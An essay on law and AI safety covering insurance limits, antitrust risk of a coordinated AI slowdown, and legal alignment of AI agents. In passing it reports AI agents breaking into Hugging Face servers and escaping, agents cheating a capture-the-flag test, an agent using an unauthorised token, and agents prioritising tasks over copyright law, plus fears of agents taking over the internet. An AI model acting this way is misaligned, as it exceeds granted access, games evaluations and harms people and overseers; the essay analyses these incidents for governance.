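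Insurers, by contrast, have been moving to limit their cover for AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes the standard forms behind many American business policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury and property damage, the main losses in a biological attack. Many policies had already excluded communicable diseases, especially after Covid-19.

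An insurer may exclude a risk it considers unlikely if the losses could all come at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a single AI failure that caused thousands of losses at once. Insurance depends on most customers not claiming in the same year, and a flaw in a widely used model could affect all of them on the same day.

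Insurers sell cover for smaller AI losses. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, reports that major insurers are testing policies for losses caused by chatbots' false statements, where the victim is easy to identify and the loss is easy to measure. The *Financial Times* also reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one of its sources thought the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million is 0.03% of the trillion-dollar loss in the example. Aon put the total capital of the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, at a little over $700 billion in 2025, so a trillion-dollar disaster would exceed all of it.

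A law requiring insurance that nobody sells would amount to a ban. It would leave private insurers in charge of AI policy, though people who think uninsurable models should stay off the market might welcome it. Governments have found another solution for nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators buy the private insurance that is available and must contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, while the law caps their total liability. Tran examines such schemes, and public compensation for vaccine injuries, as possible templates for AI, but asks why taxpayers should take on private companies' risks when the public benefit is less clear than with vaccines or energy.

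### Whether a forecast is evidence

The arithmetic above depends on a probability that nobody has observed. Ryan Calo, whose 2017 list of AI policy problems became the basis for sorting the 559 federal opinions, warned in the same article that attention to an AI apocalypse could distract policymakers from harms that were already happening. In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They consider these estimates opinions expressed as numbers, because there is no record of similar events to count and no well-tested theory to calculate from.

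American rules on expert evidence reflect the same doubt. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), a federal judge asks whether an expert's method is testable and has a known error rate before a jury can hear the evidence. The Delphi panel's 12% would probably fail as proof of how likely an attack is, and the defence could cite Saeri and colleagues' own description of it as belief.

There are good replies, though they work better for legislatures than for courts. One is that the law has always allowed some precautions without proof of harm. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a federal appeals court let the government reduce lead in petrol on evidence of a significant risk, without proof that exhaust fumes had already harmed people. It reasoned that a regulator who waits for certainty can only react to harm. However, lead had a long medical record of poisoning people in other ways, and AI-assisted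 weapons have no comparable record.

Another reply is to use Hand's formula to calculate how high the probability would have to be to justify the precaution, instead of estimating the probability itself. The judge and scholar Richard Posner used this method for several kinds of disaster in *Catastrophe* (2004). In the example, dividing the $50 million cost of the precaution by the $1 trillion harm gives 1 in 20,000. A regulator then has to defend only a judgment that the chance is above 1 in 20,000, not a forecast of exactly 1 in 10,000. A company that refuses the precaution is also relying on a forecast that the chance is below 1 in 20,000.

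The method can still be abused, because the size of the loss (L) may be as uncertain as its probability (P). An advocate who put the loss at $100 trillion could justify the same precaution at a chance of 1 in 2 million, and could justify almost any expense this way. That is a reason to prefer precautions that are cheap or useful for other purposes, such as filters that also stop ordinary misuse, and to keep measuring how much models really help people make biological weapons.

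Developers are in the best position to do that measuring. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes that they document their safety work under rules adapted from fields such as nuclear energy and aviation software, so that outsiders can check their claims. Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* argues that people cannot reliably predict how AI will behave, and that the companies that could find out have little incentive to look. Rane would have courts presume that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour, and let a company rebut the presumption with published analyses, data that others can verify and tests by independent third parties. On biological weapons, Anthropic could cite its detailed system card for Mythos 5.1, but not yet an independent assessment.

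## An agreement to slow down: safety measure or cartel

If an AI company holds back a model while outsiders assess whether it could help make a biological weapon, competitors have time to overtake the company. Many safety researchers therefore consider the competition itself a danger, and competitive dynamics was one of the 24 risks the Delphi panel rated. On 12 September 2026 the heads of several leading companies publicly supported a slowdown, and six days later paying users of their chatbots sued them over that support.

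### A danger that no single company causes

Suppose, with invented figures, that two developers each have a model that needs six more months of safety work. The market is worth $100 billion, which they split evenly if they release together. If only one skips that work and releases early, it takes $80 billion. Every early release also costs both companies an average of $20 billion each, because a serious accident would lead to lawsuits and new rules for the whole industry.

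| Payoffs in $ billion | B waits | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A 50, B 50 | A 0, B 60 |
| **A hurries** | A 60, B 0 | A 10, B 10 |

Each company makes $10 billion more by hurrying than by waiting, whatever the other does. So both hurry and make $10 billion each, although they would have made $50 billion each if both had waited. This can happen even if neither company is reckless. Game theorists call it a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the comparison to the AI companies. An agreement to wait would earn them $50 billion each, provided each could check that the other was keeping to it.

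Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016) built a more general version in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus *s* finishes first, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. If A's skill is 0.8, B's is 0.6 and both choose *s* = 0.5, A wins and the chance of disaster is 50%. B can win instead by cutting its safety below 0.3, which pushes the chance above 70%. In this model, more teams, more hostility between them and, more surprisingly, better information about how far along everyone is can each increase the danger. The model isn't based on data, and real companies can lose one release and win the next. Still, it suggests that rivals who meet to discuss safety should talk about precautions but not their progress, which is also what an antitrust lawyer would tell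 them.

Liability could also slow companies down without an agreement, so the claim that only coordination can help is too strong. In the table, if courts made a company that hurried pay another $20 billion on average, each company would do better to wait whatever the other did. But this works only while the company can afford the damages, and it can't afford the damages from a catastrophe.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, explains why he changed his position on slowing AI development. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. Now, he argues, AI is speeding up the development of its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face showed what a group of misaligned agents can do. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet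 and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies let outside evaluators work inside them, which Anthropic committed to do unilaterally. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and on limits to "unchecked AI progress". Finally, governments try to extend this to authoritarian states. Amodei calls some forms of the second step "legally challenging".

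The idea had been circulating since 28 July, when employees of the leading companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stresses that the tools were for use if a slowdown ever became necessary. By 2 August the letter had 1,324 signatories (Willison, 2026). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues that companies and governments have to lay the groundwork before they need to cooperate, because by then it will be too late to start.

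### The same table, read by an antitrust lawyer

If "wait" becomes "keep the price high" and "hurry" becomes "cut the price", the table describes the choice facing members of a cartel. Antitrust law deliberately keeps competitors in this dilemma, because customers gain when companies can't trust each other to keep prices high. The table leaves out those customers and any smaller rival that wants to enter the market.

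Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits agreements that restrain trade, which courts have long read as covering only unreasonable restraints. Courts automatically treat some agreements between competitors as unreasonable, such as those to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers, and these are called illegal *per se*. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies had bought up surplus petrol to stop prices collapsing, and the Supreme Court refused to consider whether this had rescued the market from ruinous competition.

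Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendant can respond by showing that it benefits competition, and the plaintiff can then show that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit.

When courts weigh an agreement's effects, they generally don't count a lower chance of disaster in its favour, though a safety researcher might expect them to. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court answered that the Sherman Act "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad". Engineers who worried about safety could try to persuade Congress instead. In a narrow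 exception, *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1983), a federal appeals court allowed doctors accused of boycotting chiropractors to argue that they had reasonably acted out of concern for patients. The association used that defence and lost.

Antitrust authorities have acted before against companies accused of agreeing to improve products more slowly. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled without admitting anything. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. In both cases the public allegedly got dirtier air. The AI companies can fairly argue that their agreement would improve safety, while the carmakers' agreements delayed it. They can also fairly argue that courts usually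 treat an arrangement as automatically illegal only if they know its kind well, and nobody has litigated one like this before.

Much depends on what exactly the companies agree to do:

| Conduct | Probable treatment under section 1 |
|---|---|
| One company delays its own model | Lawful, since there is no agreement |
| Companies jointly ask Congress for limits | Protected as petitioning the government |
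| Companies share a new attack or a testing method | Rule of reason, usually lawful |
| Companies adopt a common safety test, and each chooses its own release date | Rule of reason, with more risk if the test shuts out rivals |
| Companies agree on release dates or a cap on progress | Possibly illegal per se |

Amodei's first step is in the top row, and parts of his second step are in the bottom row. The open letter is petitioning, so it is a poor basis for liability, though a court can sometimes admit a petition as evidence of purpose.

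### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. Their single claim is that the companies, which are competitors, agreed to hold back output and quality in breach of section 1 (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). They are asking for an injunction and treble damages (three times the loss).

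Plaintiffs in cartel cases usually need leaked emails or a confession. This complaint relies on public statements and press reports, and says the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that it does not call the safety concerns fake. The main items are these:

- **July:** executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sign a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.
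- **12 September:** Amodei publishes the essay. Within about an hour Musk posts "Dario is right". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also respond with support.
- **14 September:** Altman says that progress should be slower than it could be, and that OpenAI will not wait for an exemption.
- **15 September:** OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirms that the company has been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

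Amodei's essay said that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A safety researcher can read this as removing the penalty for being careful, but the complaint quotes it as a description of what a cartel offers its members.

The request for a waiver can also be read either as a safety measure or as evidence against the companies. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI welcomed consistent federal safety requirements but did not need an exemption or legislation to begin work. Stan explains that the complaint uses both remarks, treating the request as proof that the companies understood the legal risk and the decision to go ahead as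 proof of intent. Altman may well have been right about much of the work, since sharing a test method rarely needs a waiver. But a lawyer would have wanted to know what the companies were discussing before anyone said in public that they didn't need an exemption.

The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself for safety, and that all of them may ask for regulation or an exemption. They object to rivals slowing down together. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, who warns that AI "could kill us all" if "private self-serving agreements" control its safety. There is some evidence that companies can slow down alone. According to Axios, Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, and Fortune reported a second pause in September after agents escaped again.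 But a safety researcher would doubt that any company could hold such a pause for a year while its competitors kept going.

The first of the suit's two obvious weaknesses is the evidence of an agreement. Competitors may lawfully watch each other and behave alike, and under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) a plaintiff must allege facts that plausibly suggest an actual agreement. Applauding an essay does not commit a company to a release date. Lehane's confirmation of joint work is stronger evidence, but it did not include SpaceXAI, so the case against Musk's company seems to depend largely on a three-word post.

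The second weakness in the plaintiffs' case is the loss they claim. They say that subscribers pay the same monthly price for a product that improves more slowly, which they call a quality-adjusted overcharge. If a $20 subscription were worth 10% less than it would have been under competition, the overcharge would be $2 a month, or $72 a year after trebling. With 10 million subscribers, that is $720 million a year. But someone would have to estimate how good the models would otherwise have been, and the plaintiffs concede in their complaint that the agreement has not yet affected any product. The subscribers are therefore suing over a predicted loss, much as someone worried about an AI catastrophe would have to. Antitrust law does allow an injunction against a threatened loss.

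By 3 October the plaintiffs had served all four companies and none had responded, according to Levine. OpenAI's response was due on 14 October and the others' a day later. The court had not certified a class, and it scheduled the first case conference for 23 December.

### Exemption or guidance

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat competing AI firms that agree that safety requires slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities. One position it offered was that existing law is already enough to distinguish genuine safety cooperation from a plain restraint of trade. The other was that such agreements carry obvious legal risk whatever the motive, so an exemption or guidance is needed.

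The Chamber, a business lobby, says that most respondents resisted a formal exemption but gives no head count. Of the seven anonymous replies it quotes, six reject an exemption and the seventh wants "an exemption or guidance" for explicit coordination. Four of the six would welcome guidance from the agencies. Opponents of an exemption argued that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. They also argued that Congress might act for short-term political reasons or write a rule that technology soon made obsolete, whereas an agency can withdraw bad guidance fairly easily. One respondent cited *Professional Engineers* and warned that if safety can excuse a restraint, other worthy aims will be used as excuses too. Another thought the developers had already shown that their incentives do not keep people safe, and preferred regulation in advance.

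Several respondents recommended a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. In 2020 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission promised to answer requests about Covid-19 within seven days, so a quick reply is possible. The two agencies are also rewriting their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

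But a letter from the department does not bind private plaintiffs, so it could not have stopped the subscribers from suing. Another existing law requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and limits damages to the actual loss if the partners notify the government. It generally does not cover agreements that restrict the partners' other research, as a slowdown would. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, still argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Miller's argument is convincing for the middle rows of the table above, but much less so for the last.

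Congress has written narrow exemptions before. A 2015 statute let companies exchange information about cyber threats but did not let them fix prices. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports an attempt to create an exemption for AI, but Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies as seeking an exemption for a coordinated slowdown that is much broader than the waiver in Amodei's essay. In Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time. Those requests are less contradictory than he implies. A company in this dilemma should want either one, since both would stop a rival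 from taking advantage of its caution.

### Who is in the room

*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) is a good basis for the lawyers' suspicion. A private association wrote a fire safety code that most American states adopted, and it was considering whether to approve plastic pipe for electrical wiring. Steel-pipe makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies had raised real questions about toxic fumes, but they were also protecting their sales. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict for the plastic-pipe maker because the steel companies had won by packing the meeting with their recruits rather than by persuading the members.

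Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could lock the companies into their current order, but it could also give outsiders time to catch up, so the leader's advantage is less certain than it looks. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an exemption a ruse, though they also propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

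The researchers' model and the subscribers' complaint each leave out people who could lose. The researchers' model omits small developers that cannot afford the agreed tests and patients who would have benefited from a better AI model a year sooner. The complaint concerns what subscribers paid for, and under *Professional Engineers* it is hard to see how a court could consider the people an accident would hurt, most of whom are not subscribers.

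A statute would remove the need for an agreement. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and wrote that keeping control of a model depends partly on its developers delaying it at signs of trouble, by choice or because the law requires it. If four rivals agreed on a rule about when to hold models back, they would invite another suit like *Buist*, but Congress could impose the same rule on them and on any company that refused to join. Large companies could still shape the rule to suit themselves. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not forbid railroads from campaigning for laws that would hurt trucking firms, even if that was their purpose.

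## Lawyers and safety researchers working together

Two and a half years before *Buist v. Anthropic*, eight legal scholars asked whether companies that agreed to pause AI development would break antitrust law. Their question was one of 64 in *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety* (Arbel, Copus et al., 2024) that they hoped other lawyers would take up.

### From a workshop to a field

The list grew out of a workshop in August 2023, when more than 20 legal scholars, policy experts and safety specialists met at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. Several of the questions have since become real disputes, including how tort law should assign liability when an AI system with no human user causes harm, which is close to Hugging Face's problem. But none of the 64 questions mentions discrimination. Arbel and colleagues were concerned with large-scale harm to "human life, limb, and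 freedom", so the lawyers who joined the field mostly adopted its narrower idea of safety.

They argued that lawyers are useful because alignment is a form of the principal-agent problem. In that problem, a principal gives a task to an agent who may want something different and whom the principal can't fully watch. For example, if a shop pays its sales staff for every sale, customers may return half the goods, because the shop rewarded sales when it wanted satisfied customers. OpenAI similarly rewarded its agents for capturing flags when it wanted to measure their hacking skill, and some of them looked for the answers.

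Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who worked on the off-switch game, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compared alignment to contracts in 2019. No contract covers every situation. A removal worker paid for each box will still walk around a vase, because the worker knows the employer would want that even if the contract doesn't mention vases. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes may knock the vase over.

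The comparison works less well for remedies, because the law mostly controls human agents through consequences. Suppose an employee could gain $1,000 from a fraud, with a 10% chance of getting caught and paying $20,000. The expected penalty is $2,000, which is more than the gain. An AI agent has no money to lose and can't go to prison, so any penalty falls on a company. But a developer can change a model's behavior directly by retraining it, which no employer can do with its staff. Legal experience is therefore more useful for deciding what an AI agent should do than for making it do so.

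After the workshop, the new Center for Law & AI Risk offered scholars a place to discuss drafts, and the Center for AI Safety was willing to provide computing power to lawyers who needed it. The Institute for Law & AI reported that it grew from 20 to 28 staff in 2025 and received 9.5 times as many fellowship applications as the year before (LawAI, 2026). Its director, Christoph Winter, gave the EU's AI Office legal advice on the code of practice, whose safety chapter was led mostly by AI researchers. The University of Alabama's law school held a roundtable on AI safety law.

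In August 2025 the institute brought more than 40 scholars of law, computer science and related subjects to Cambridge for three days. Three of the eight people who wrote the 2024 list, Yonathan Arbel, Kevin Frazier and Peter Salib, also co-wrote the report on that meeting. A fourth, Noam Kolt, led the main survey of the ideas discussed there. The field is still small, and most of its members are academics who don't advise AI companies or their customers.

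### A weekend in London

AI-Plans held an event in London on 25 and 26 October 2025 to try to reach practising lawyers. It had already run a two-week event on liability, the *AI & Liability Ideathon* (2024). This time it paired lawyers with technical safety researchers. The lawyer developed a legal strategy, and the researcher wrote a risk report to support it. AI-Plans' *AI Safety Law-a-Thon* lists three challenges. In one, teams had to work out who should pay when a system discriminates: the maker of the underlying model, the software company that built on it, or a broker. In another, they had to prepare a countersuit against a large developer whose standard contract pushes liability onto its customers.

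The third challenge, "The Non-Replication Trap", best shows why a lawyer might need a researcher. Suppose a company trains a developer's model further for its own purposes, and the product then harms someone. To decide who is at fault, a court might have an expert run the same prompts on the original model, and blame the company if the harmful output doesn't reappear. But if the original model fails on one prompt in 1,000, an expert who runs 500 prompts has a 61% chance of seeing no failure, since 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61. It would take about 3,000 prompts to bring that chance down to 5%. A lawyer may not think to ask how many prompts the expert ran, while a researcher who would ask may not know which side has to prove the point.

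The lawyer behind the event was Katalina Hernandez, who works on AI governance and data protection. In *Katalina Hernandez's Shortform*, Hernandez suspected that companies would examine contracts with AI developers far more closely if senior lawyers understood alignment risks. In Hernandez's experience, most law firms concentrate on contract terms, intellectual property and privacy, and overlook that a model's behaviour could change and wreck a deal six months after signing. Greenberg Traurig's list of AI exposure fits that description fairly well. Since the Hugging Face intrusion, though, some firms have told clients to consider what a system might do to achieve its objective.

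Within two days of the announcement, more than 45 lawyers had signed up, including a partner at a multinational firm and an airline's lead counsel. The organisers still needed at least 40 technical researchers. AI-Plans reports on its page that 140 people attended but doesn't give the number from each profession. In the comments on the announcement, someone with a legal background asked why busy professionals would give up a weekend for organisers with no obvious track record, and worried that the event would be a pleasant social occasion where little got done. Hernandez replied that AI-Plans had run successful hackathons before and that confirmed participants would receive preparatory material.

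Neither AI-Plans nor Hernandez appears to have published the teams' work or the judges' verdicts. In June 2026 Hernandez's list of posts included both announcements of the event but nothing about its results. So outsiders can't tell whether the pairs wrote better arguments than the lawyers would have written alone.

Hernandez has also shown how a lawyer can improve a safety proposal. Some campaigners want to ban any AI that could cause human extinction, but a ban defined by that outcome is unworkable because nobody could prove a breach in time. Hernandez argues that a ban needs measurable precursors, as in nuclear arms control, and cites 8 kg of plutonium as an example. Inspectors treat that amount as roughly enough for a bomb, and although it is not a legal limit, the example still supports the argument. California's threshold of 10^26 operations is a precursor of this kind, and Kaplan's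 disclosure about Anthropic's models shows how quickly such a threshold can go out of date.

### Comparing the two professions directly

Hernandez has described the audience of one popular newsletter as compliance lawyers who take AI safety to mean "don't be racist" rather than "don't kill everyone". This is one lawyer's impression, and no survey has been found that tests it by asking lawyers and machine learning researchers the same questions about AI risk. The studies of compliance work inside firms examined how people apply the AI Act, not how they understand the risks of AI.

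Saeri and colleagues have made the data from their Delphi study public, but a comparison of its legal and technical experts' answers would be weak even if the data record each person's field. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, so the lawyers on it are unlikely to be typical. Each expert also rated only risks within their own expertise, so a lawyer and an engineer may have rated different ones.

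A better test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give members of both professions the facts of the PocketOS deletion and ask each person which risk is most serious. If 60% of one profession and 40% of the other chose the same risk, a survey of about 100 people from each would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Law as a source of aims

In most of the cases so far, lawyers apply the law to a company after its AI system has done something. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) calls this treating law as an umpire, and proposes that law could also be a coach, guiding the system as it decides what to do. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to book a room at the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on the day of the Indianapolis 500, and the room costs $1,000. The assistant could pay, or find an equally good and much cheaper room in Indianapolis. Under the law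 of agency, it should act for the user and ignore any commission OpenAI would earn. The rules for interpreting contracts suggest it should look at the user's past bookings and ordinary commercial practice. Criminal law forbids it to hack the hotel for a better rate, even if the user wouldn't mind.

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, call this approach legal alignment. The 17 authors include lawyers, computer scientists and philosophers. They divide the field by what an AI system could take from law, and each part bears on an incident already described:

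| What the system takes from law | Kolt and colleagues' example | How it might apply to an earlier incident |
|---|---|---|
| The content of legal rules | A coding agent respects licences when it builds a website | OpenAI's agents treat entering Hugging Face's servers as off limits |
| Methods of interpretation | An assistant that has to "respect privacy" considers similar cases and the instruction's purpose before it unmasks an anonymous account | Claude asks whether "this is a simulation" still holds once the target looks real |
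| Legal structures, such as agency | A financial assistant stays within its authority and asks when unsure | The PocketOS agent asks before it uses a token that nobody gave it |

The approach in the first row would avoid a problem that prosecutors face. American hacking law punishes intentional access, and nobody at OpenAI intended the agents to enter Hugging Face. Kolt and colleagues want AI systems to follow the rules that would apply to a human, whether or not those rules legally bind the systems. A human who did what the agents did would plainly have broken into Hugging Face on purpose, so a developer can train a model not to do it without waiting for a court to decide whose intent counts.

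*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports on a meeting in Cambridge about law-following AI agents, which refuse illegal orders and refuse to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. Some scholars want legislation to require this in certain settings.

The case for AI agents that refuse unlawful orders is strongest in government. An official who gives an unlawful order may have legal immunity or expect a pardon, but still needs subordinates to carry it out, and they may refuse out of conscience or fear of prosecution. An AI agent that does whatever its user wants would not refuse. At the workshop, some participants thought ordinary liability could control private companies. Others doubted that insurers would make AI companies more careful, since they seem not to have done so in cybersecurity. Few disputed that liability would deter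 government AI agents less than it deters human officials.

Early tests suggest that AI agents don't reliably follow rules that get in the way of a task. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) found that agents tend to put finishing a task ahead of complying with American copyright law. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) introduces a test in which completing the task directly conflicts with regulations, and examines every step an agent takes. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. For example, an agent rewarded only for finishing tasks can learn to neglect whatever isn't scored.

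"Follow the law" can mean refusing to break it or weighing the expected legal consequences of an action. In 2022 Cullen O'Keefe sketched a procedure, which Boeglin reproduces, that uses both. If an action is clearly illegal, the agent doesn't take it. If it may be illegal, the agent gets a legal opinion and weighs the expected legal consequences against the benefit to its user. Suppose a possibly illegal action would earn the user $50,000 and carries a 10% chance of a $200,000 penalty. The expected penalty is $20,000, so the agent would go ahead. It would then have adopted the liability view of risk, which counts harm to other people only if the penalty reflects it. Boeglin rejects the idea that developers should only minimise liability, and argues that AI systems also need ethical commitments that go beyond the law.

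### Vague, conflicting and unjust laws

Boeglin argues that a model can learn law more easily than ethics, because lawyers agree about what is legal more than people agree about what is right. Boeglin's evidence is that American appeals courts uphold more than 90% of the trial court decisions they review. This is weak evidence of agreement, since appeals courts defer to trial judges on many points. Judges in Washington and California read the same four Meta documents and disagreed about privilege, although they were applying different law.

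Some of the most important legal rules are deliberately vague, above all the duty to take reasonable care. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a study in which people judged whether leaving out a precaution was negligent. They gave more weight to how common the precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness, and language models did the same. But in *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand's court held tug owners liable for lacking radios that few other owners supplied. A model that learned reasonable care from ordinary people might therefore copy what most companies do, while one that learned it from Hand would compare costs and benefits. Either could fairly be described as following the law.

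It can also be unclear which country's law an AI system should follow. Kolt and colleagues note that it could be the law of the place where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is, or where the people it affects live. Suppose a user in London asks an agent to copy a language model onto a server in Munich, and the model has memorised GEMA's lyrics. The Munich court would probably treat the model as containing a copy of the lyrics, whereas the English court held that an image generator's weights were not an infringing copy. The agent could always obey the strictest law that might apply, but then one country's censorship rules could limit what people elsewhere can ask.

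Unjust laws are the hardest problem. Kolt and colleagues say that a well-aligned system clearly shouldn't follow laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. But deciding which laws to disobey requires a moral standard from outside the law, and one of the main attractions of using law was avoiding arguments over moral standards. They suggest international human rights as one possible answer, which works reasonably well for extreme cases but less well for, say, a tax law that hurts a minority too small to change it. Boeglin replies that flaws in the law are a reason to reform it for everyone, not to give AI different rules. That is a fair point, but reform can take decades, and in the meantime an agent that follows only the law would carry out cruel but legal orders that human officials sometimes refuse.

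Obeying every law could also be harmful. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that won't break the speed limit in a medical emergency. Boeglin suggests that AI should focus on avoiding serious risks of breaking laws that carry real penalties and that governments regularly enforce. But enforcement changes with politics. In 2025 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission decided to close discrimination complaints that relied only on unequal effects on different groups. Under Boeglin's rule, a hiring agent might give less weight to those effects from then on, although Congress had not changed the statute.

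### Old boxes and new ones

Some lawyers doubt that AI needs special legal treatment. *The Alignment Mistake* (Slee, 2025) relays law professor Kiel Brennan-Marquez's argument that law works by sorting things into categories. For example, a house counts as real property for tax purposes and a boat doesn't. When someone builds a houseboat, lawyers can argue about which category it belongs in, create a new one, or redesign the whole set. Brennan-Marquez says that the technology industry always asks for a new category, which is almost always a bad idea because it discards what courts learned from the old ones. In his view, a self-driving car should fall under either negligence or strict liability.

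Slee applies the talk's argument to alignment. Social media companies avoided many of the rules for journalism, advertising and gossip by grouping them all as "content". Slee fears that the term "alignment" could likewise help companies escape responsibility for their products, and calls this "liability laundering". Slee also concedes that the end of humanity would deserve a new category if anything did.

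Legal alignment partly answers this objection because it relies heavily on existing legal categories. Boeglin writes that people who work on alignment treat the problem as more specific to AI than it is, and that the law has dealt with similar problems for centuries. Kolt and colleagues agree up to a point, but warn that some conduct that is harmless when one person does it becomes dangerous when millions of fast AI agents do. They also point out that intent, which many laws require, is hard to apply to machines.

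Brennan-Marquez's argument is convincing for most of the harms that have already happened. Negligence fits the Hugging Face intrusion reasonably well, and product liability may fit the chatbot suits. The argument is less convincing for a catastrophe, because a company that can't pay the damages has the same limited incentive to prevent harm under negligence as under strict liability. California's reporting rules also cover some dangers before anyone has a claim. Lawmakers can still borrow from older fields, however. For example, the proposal to approve AI models before release borrows from the rules for medicines.

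O'Keefe's proposal comes closest to what Slee fears. It would make a law-following AI agent a "legal actor", with legal duties but no rights. Some participants in Cambridge worried that this would draw attention away from developers. Others thought it unworkable to hold an AI system to duties without giving it rights such as legal counsel and appeal. Kolt and colleagues' version doesn't need the new category. A developer can train an agent to obey hacking law while courts still treat the agent as a product. Kolt and colleagues state that this training does not excuse the developer if the agent breaks the law anyway.
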